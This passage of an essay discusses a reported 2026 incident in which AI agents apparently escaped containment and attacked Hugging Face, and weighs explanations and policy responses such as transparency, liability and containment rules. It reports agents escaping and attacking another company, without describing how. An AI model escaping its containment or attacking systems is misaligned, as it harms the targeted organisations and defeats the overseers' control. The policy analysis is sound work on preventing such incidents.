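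Both explanations can be true, because one is about what the agents could do and the other is about who let them do it. Neither depends on when AGI arrives. The attack does somewhat challenge the agreement in the common-ground essay that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and could not act independently for long. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, reported that an agent began to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Two days may not count as long, but people usually expect less independence from a tool.

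Both groups could support the first demands made after the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", other AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details, and a member of Congress complained that there were no real regulations to keep people safe (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026)). A full public account of the incident would help safety researchers learn how the agents behaved and help critics establish what OpenAI had neglected.

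The next steps are harder to share. A regulator could make companies pay for the damage their agents cause, or require stronger containment before they train more capable ones. It could pass both rules, but it would have to divide its inspectors between them. Someone who expects far more capable agents within a year would send most of the inspectors to the leading AI companies' test environments, while someone who expects slow progress might leave more of them to check the systems that courts and employers already use.
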